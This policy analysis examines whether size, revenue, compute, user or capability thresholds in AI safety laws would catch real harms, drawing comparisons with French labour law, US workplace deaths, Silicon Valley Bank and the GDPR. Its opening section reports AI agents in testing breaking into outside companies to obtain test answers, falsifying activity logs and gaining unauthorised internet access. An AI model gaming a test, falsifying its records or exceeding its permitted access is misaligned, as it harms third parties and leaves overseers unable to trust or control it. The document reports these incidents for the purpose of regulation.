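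In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. According to an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, about 700 agents took part, apparently to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, and some falsified parts of their activity logs (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into three organizations during testing. In one case, a real company happened to have the same internet domain as a fictional target, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* list.

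OpenAI was well above every threshold that California's SB 53 sets for companies, but it didn't have to report the breach. A state official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He meant the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which sets a separate threshold for events.

Of the law's four categories of incident, two require a death or injury, and one requires an actual catastrophe as the law defines it. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. LawAI, a legal research group, thought the breach might meet parts of that definition, given the agents' behavior. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

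OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues likewise say California needs to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

Europe has a similar difficulty. The Commission asked both companies for information in October, which *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls the first test of the AI Act's enforcement. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and both companies' models were in testing when the incidents happened. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the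 incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) found that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies that broadly.

OpenAI later stopped work twice. In August, according to Fortune (2026), it paused some internal work on a forthcoming model, Astra, which had reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. The threshold worked as intended, because the company acted on a test result before any harm had occurred. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in response to an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now runs frontier training without live internet access.

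### Eleven cases and five bases

The table shows whether a duty triggered by each threshold would have applied to the party best placed to prevent the harm. The thresholds are 250 employees; $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, as in California; 10^26 training operations; a million monthly users, as in the Illinois bill; and a hacking or weapons test result that would require extra safeguards.

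The compute column covers any model the party had trained by the time of the incident, as the state laws do, while the capability column covers only the model involved. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so several entries are only probable.

| Case | Party best placed | Headcount | Revenue | 10^26 operations | Users | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudify sites | Site operators | Probably not | No | No | A few sites | No |
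| Suicide after use of Chai, 2023 | Chai | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Suicide after use of Character.AI, 2024 | Character.AI | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Abuse images from open models | Stable Diffusion's developers | No | No | No | Unknown | No |
| Grok's sexual images, 2026 | xAI | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Suicides after use of ChatGPT, 2025 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | No |
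| Break-ins using Claude, 2025 | Anthropic | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Covert campaigns using ChatGPT, 2026 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Claude's breaches in testing, 2026 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Unknown |
| Research model's internet access, 2026 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably |

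The first four cases were included because the companies were small, so the headcount and revenue columns mostly reflect how the cases were sorted. Still, they show that serious harm has come from companies on both sides of those thresholds. Anthropic had well over 250 employees at the time of the 2025 break-ins but was probably still below California's revenue threshold.

The compute threshold misses all four small-actor cases, and lowering it wouldn't help much. To cover GPT-J, a legislature would have to set it at about 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the European figure. That threshold would also cover many harmless models and come close to covering the insurer's letter sorter. The danger in Chai's app came from what the company did with an ordinary model, which training compute doesn't measure.

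Thresholds based on user numbers are better at covering the developers behind diffuse harms. A threshold of a million monthly users would cover Chai, Character.AI, Grok and ChatGPT, while the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million would miss the first two. But even a million would miss most nudify sites, and nobody knows how many people use a downloaded model. California's companion-chatbot law, which has no size threshold, would have covered both Chai and Character.AI had it been in force.

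A duty based on a company's reach would cover the breaches by agents only by coincidence. It would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic because they have millions of customers, but the danger came from models that were still being tested. Compute and capability are better criteria for these cases, provided the duties begin before release.

A capability test for hacking or weapons would not have prevented the fake nudes or helped the people in crisis, because it is designed to detect a different danger. A legislature could require tests of how chatbots respond to suicidal users and whether image tools undress real people, and apply those tests to products of any size.

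In these cases, the harms from small actors were diffuse and came from cheap models, while the incidents closest to the catastrophes that frontier laws address came from two companies with some of the most capable models. This fits the view that the basis for safety obligations should depend on the type of harm.

Differences in disclosure could also explain the second half of the pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic told the public about their agents, and a less forthcoming company might have kept quiet. As of December 2026, several smaller developers, including Moonshot, have models that are good at hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* raises the question of how often such breaches happen elsewhere, and no public record shows how often they do.

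### Why the record can't supply rates

Eleven famous cases can show that a kind of harm is possible and that a given threshold would miss it, but not how common the harm is. Four of the cases come from small actors and seven from large ones, which doesn't mean that large developers cause 64% of the harm, because famous cases aren't a representative sample. To estimate a rate, a researcher would need all the incidents above some level of severity, or a random sample of them, and the number of people using each product.

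The record is even less informative about catastrophes. No AI model is known to have caused a catastrophe, as the state laws define it, in the four years since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. At 95% confidence, four years without a catastrophe rule out only a constant yearly chance above about 53%, and everyone in the debate already believes the chance is lower than that.

The incident record of the past four years is also an imperfect guide to the next four. No model released before 2026 could complete the 32-step network attack, so most of the record comes from models without the ability that now worries regulators. If a small developer has had no incidents with a weak model, that is little evidence about what will happen when it releases a strong one.

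## Natural experiments: size exemptions in other industries

Incident records for AI are too patchy to show whether small developers are safer than large ones. Other industries have tied duties to size for decades and keep better records, so economists have measured some of the results. In a *natural experiment*, researchers compare similar firms that a law or an event has placed under different rules. Of the four cases below, French labor law comes closest to a natural experiment. The others are a comparison of death rates, the failure of one bank and a before-and-after study of websites, so they support weaker conclusions.

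### French firms at 50 employees

A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council, which represents the staff to management, and give it a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. It must also form a health and safety committee, share profits with employees and send the labor ministry detailed monthly reports on its employment contracts.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012, revised 2016) estimated the cost of these duties in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using French firms' tax returns from 1995 to 2007. In most countries, the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. In the French returns, unusually many manufacturers reported just under 50 employees and unusually few reported slightly more. The smooth decline resumed above about 58 employees, but at a lower level. Firms also seemed reluctant to move from 49 employees. About 12%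 of firms with 49 employees had exactly 49 again the next year, while 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52 kept the same number.

The economists then calculated how much the duties would have to cost firms to distort the pattern this much. The answer was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor, less a fixed amount worth about 94% of one worker's yearly wage. For a firm with 50 employees, that is 50 × 0.023 − 0.94, or about a fifth of one worker's yearly wage. For a firm with 200, it is more than three and a half years' wages. The 2.3% depends on an assumption about how quickly firms become less efficient as they grow, and other assumptions gave estimates from 0.7% to 5.9%.

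Garicano and colleagues estimate the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Almost all of the 1.3% is the cost of complying, and only 0.02% of GDP is output lost because people work in the wrong firms. Small firms gained because they could hire at lower wages and were exempt from the duties. A later study of more than 150,000 firms, which ITIF (2021) summarizes, found that the regulations also held back innovation at firms with just under 50 employees.

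These studies generally relied on the headcount that employers reported on their tax returns. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda et al., 2022) instead used payroll records, which are hard to falsify because errors bring heavy fines. The crowding at 49 disappeared in these records. Many firms had under-reported, and those with 50 or 51 employees tended to declare 49.

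The false figure also helped these firms avoid the duties. About 25% of firms declaring 49 employees had a works council, and the share rose to about 60% once the declared number passed 49. The share showed practically no jump when the real number reached 50. A wrong headcount on a tax return carries little risk because the tax doesn't depend on it, but that headcount is often the only one a union can look up.

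Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting but doubted that it mattered much. They noted that hours per worker rose by about 3.6% just below the threshold, which suggested that firms were giving existing staff more hours instead of hiring. But under-reporting could produce a similar rise, because dividing 51 people's hours by a declared headcount of 49 gives a result 4% too high. They also argued that their estimate came mainly from the shortage of larger firms, not from the crowding just below the threshold. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, the working paper behind the French brief, finds that this shortage disappears in the payroll data too. The 3.4% estimate is therefore probably much too high, although the duties must cost something or firms wouldn't avoid them.

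The French case suggests that some companies near an AI threshold will misreport the number before they change what it measures. Developers calculate their own training compute and rarely publish it, so a regulator would do well to check the figure against someone else's records, such as the data center's bill for chip time. Crowding just below an AI threshold may not last as long. A French bakery chain can stay at 49 employees for decades, but a developer that keeps its training runs just below 10^26 operations will fall behind as competitors' runs grow.

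It also matters whether a cost is one-time or recurring. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) models the French duties as a one-time cost on first reaching 50 employees plus a yearly payroll tax. Writing a first safety framework is mostly a one-time cost, while the cost of an annual audit recurs like the payroll tax. A subsidy for the first framework would weaken developers' incentive to stay just below a threshold, and those that crossed it would still owe annual audits.

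### Deaths in small workplaces and in small firms

American companies with ten or fewer employees don't have to keep routine injury records, but they must still report any death, any amputation and any injury that puts a worker in the hospital, according to the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations. Workplaces of that size are also exempt from routine inspections, and small firms pay lower fines, according to RAND, a research institute.

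This relief would be easiest to defend if small workplaces were safe. *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?* (Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) checked this using 17,481 deaths that federal and state safety inspectors investigated between 1992 and 2001. It separated the size of the site where a person died from the size of the firm that owned it. The table gives yearly deaths per 100,000 manufacturing workers for some combinations of site and firm size.

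| Employees at the site | Firm with 1–19 | Firm with 20–49 | Firm with 50–99 | Firm with 250–499 | Firm with 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 3.4 | 21.7 | 24.3 | 14.5 | 8.2 |
| 20–49 | | 2.3 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 50–99 | | | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 or more | | | | | 1.1 |

Small sites had the highest death rates, but small firms did not. Ten-person workshops that were independent companies had a death rate of 3.4, while ten-person depots belonging to firms of 60 had a rate of 24.3. Mendeloff and colleagues had expected small firms to do worse, because insurers rarely lower a small firm's premiums when it has fewer accidents, and such firms have little safety expertise of their own. They suggest that having the owner on site may protect workers, but offer this only as a guess.

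The highest rates in the table are the least certain. The deaths come from inspectors' files and the number of workers from the census. If the inspectors sometimes recorded a crew's location as a separate small site and the census didn't, the rate at small sites of medium-sized firms would look too high. RAND's researchers also analyzed a different subset of the data and found that at every site size the death rate rose with firm size until firms reached 1,000 employees, then fell. This is consistent with the study's finding that the smallest firms weren't the most dangerous, but it contradicts the finding that they had the highest death rate among sites with more than 100 workers.

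The study also doesn't test the exemptions, because it compares firms of different sizes rather than the same firms under different rules. The closest evidence is the trend over time. Death rates fell at least as much at sites exempt from routine inspections as at larger sites, so RAND doubts that ending the exemption would have saved many lives. The researchers counted deaths because they believed small firms were especially likely to under-report minor injuries. Excusing those firms from keeping records makes that problem worse. California's incident reports will also be incomplete for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

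The most useful result for AI is that smaller sites were more dangerous but smaller firms were safer. Data on sites alone would have made small businesses look dangerous. The nearest equivalent of a site in AI is a model or a product, and a developer's headcount is as poor a guide to the risk of one of its models as a manufacturer's payroll is to the risk of one of its depots. The American exemption also follows the split suggested earlier for AI, since it excuses small firms from paperwork but not from the safety standards.

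### Silicon Valley Bank and the $250 billion threshold

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter rules for American banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which rules to apply between $100 billion and $250 billion. Supporters argued that banks below $250 billion posed less risk to the financial system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*.

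Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had just over $200 billion in assets when its depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023. It failed within days. The government feared the panic would spread to other banks, so it guaranteed all of SVB's deposits, including those above the insurance limit.

In its review that April, the Federal Reserve worked out what the old rules would have required. SVB would have needed enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In February 2023 it had 82.6% of that amount, a shortfall of about $14 billion. It would also have had to count losses on some of its bonds, which would have reduced its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%. In 2020, supervisors would have begun testing how it would cope with a crisis, whereas under the new rules the first test was due in 2024.

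The review acknowledged that SVB might have behaved differently under the old rules, which weakens the comparison. The bank might have kept its assets and foreign business small enough to avoid the extra requirements, or met them by holding different assets. The review concluded that stricter rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, as Fortune (2023) reported.

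Others put less weight on the threshold. A separate Congressional Research Service note (2023) gives the argument that rules for banks of every size should have caught SVB's problems, including its exposure to rising interest rates. American Action Forum, a think tank, blames inflation and the Federal Reserve's response to it. SVB had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The supervisors had therefore seen much of the trouble but failed to make the bank fix it.

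The two explanations partly overlap. The review also blamed the 2018 law for a "less assertive supervisory approach", according to The American Prospect (2026), a left-leaning magazine. If so, raising the threshold weakened enforcement of rules that Congress had left in place.

The dispute has since become political. Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, objected in 2023 that the review was the work of a single board member (Central Banking, *Fed’s Bowman questions Barr’s bank failures report*). In 2026 she hired outside consultants for a new review and called the collapse a failure of supervision and of the bank's management (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed’s Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators replied that the consultants had close ties to the official who designed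 the looser 2019 rules, which Bowman had voted for. According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the new review found that examiners were slow to act on risks they had identified.

It's impossible to tell from one failure how much each cause contributed. The evidence shows that the higher threshold removed or delayed checks that would have exposed SVB's shortage of cash, but not that those checks would have saved the bank.

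SVB also grew faster than stricter rules took effect. Some began to apply in July 2022, after it passed $100 billion, but long transition periods delayed several others until after it failed. California's revenue threshold has a similar delay because it is based on the previous calendar year.

Congress left the $50 billion figure unchanged for eight years. If the economy grew 5% a year in nominal terms, a bank that started with $34 billion and grew at the same rate would have passed $50 billion by the end. In October 2026, Bowman announced plans to raise the size thresholds for tougher standards (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). The Federal Reserve is also considering automatic adjustments every five years (EconoTimes, 2026, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

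Five years would be far too long between adjustments to a compute threshold. Even with threefold algorithmic progress a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 240 in that time. Regulators would also have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, rather than raise it as they would a dollar threshold to account for inflation.

### Scores that combine several indicators

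Regulators identify the world's most important banks by size and four other indicators. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of regulators, scores each large bank on its size, its links with other financial firms, how hard it would be to replace, its complexity and its cross-border business. The score is the bank's average share of the worldwide totals for these five indicators, and a bank that scores at least 1.3% must hold extra capital.

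Suppose one bank has 2% of the total for size but 0.5% for each of the other four indicators. Its average is 0.8%, so it doesn't have to hold extra capital. A bank half that size, with 1.5% for each of the other four, averages 1.4% and does. A size threshold low enough to cover the second bank would also cover the first.

Eight American banks are on the global list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*. SVB was far too small and simple to be on it. The Federal Reserve's 2019 rule for large banks also used five indicators, including foreign business and short-term borrowing from other institutions, and it put SVB in the least strict of its four categories. None of the five directly measured the share of deposits above the insurance limit, even though the holders of those deposits had the most reason to run. Several indicators help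 only if one of them measures how the harm would happen.

How a rule combines measures also matters. Before 2019, the strictest liquidity and capital rules applied to a bank with $250 billion in assets *or* $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB never reached the asset threshold but passed the foreign exposure threshold in 2020, so the old rule would have covered it. A rule that averages its measures can miss a single extreme value. If a model scored 100 out of 100 for danger in biology and 10 in each of four other subjects, its average would be only 28.

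A legislature worried about catastrophes should therefore cover a model that exceeds any one of several thresholds. Under the financial conditions in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer counts as large only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending threshold. The EU's AI Act lists seven criteria for designating a model below 10^25 operations but gives them no weights. A published formula like the Basel Committee's would let developers work out in advance whether the Commission was likely to designate their models.

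### The GDPR and the suppliers that websites kept

If size exemptions excuse some dangerous firms, a legislature could instead give every firm the same duties. The EU nearly did this in its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which authorities began enforcing on May 25, 2018. The GDPR excuses many organizations with fewer than 250 employees from some record-keeping, but most of its other duties apply regardless of size.

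Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, give two main reasons why such a law might help large companies: they have more resources for compliance, and their customers may prefer them because their products are better. Their published paper, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracks more than 27,000 leading websites' use of technology from outside suppliers, such as advertising and audience-measurement companies. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU residents fell by 15%. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%.

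Economists usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. If three suppliers' shares changed from 50%, 30% and 20% to 60%, 25% and 15%, that sum would rise by about 17%.

The study's main weakness is that it covers a short period. AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* describes the effect as short-term, and some websites may have dropped suppliers out of caution until they knew how strict the authorities would be. The study also doesn't measure what compliance cost the suppliers or how much privacy people gained. The law was partly intended to make websites share data with fewer companies.

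*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) estimated that the GDPR reduced profits by about 8% at the companies exposed to it, and by nearly twice as much at small technology companies. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Uniform duties therefore seem to have burdened small firms more, as expected when compliance has fixed costs.

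But exempting small suppliers might not have protected them. Under the GDPR, a website is responsible for choosing suppliers that handle data properly, so it has a reason to pick a well-known one. The insurer from the earlier examples could face the same incentive when buying a language model for its letter sorter. If the law held the insurer partly responsible for the model, its lawyers might reject a start-up because no auditor had examined it. A small developer would then benefit more from a cheap, standard test whose results it could show customers than from an exemption.

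The comparison with the GDPR fits frontier duties less well, because the GDPR covers millions of organizations, including dentists and sports clubs, whereas a threshold of 10^26 operations covers only companies that can pay for a very large training run. A uniform duty for those companies would still burden Moonshot more than Google, but it wouldn't apply to the small businesses for which the evidence of harm is strongest.

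### Products that anyone can copy

In most of these industries, a firm's size limits how much harm it can do. At the highest rate in the table of workplace deaths, a site with 19 workers would average one death about every 217 years, so a regulator who wrongly exempted it would do little harm. SVB came closest to being an exception, because panic can spread from one bank to others, but the government could still stop the damage by guaranteeing deposits.

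None of the four cases involved a product that anyone in the world could copy for free and that its maker couldn't recall. The closest is the case of companies that supply code to websites, since one small company's code can run on a million pages. But that code usually runs from the supplier's own servers, so the supplier can change it or switch it off. A developer with 19 employees can't do that to copies of an open-weight model it has released, and the number of people the model could harm doesn't depend on how many people the developer employs.

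The evidence from other industries therefore applies best to AI products that stay on their makers' servers and do diffuse harm. A companion app with 5,000 users can hurt roughly 5,000 people, much as a small factory can injure only its workers, so mistakenly exempting either one does limited harm.
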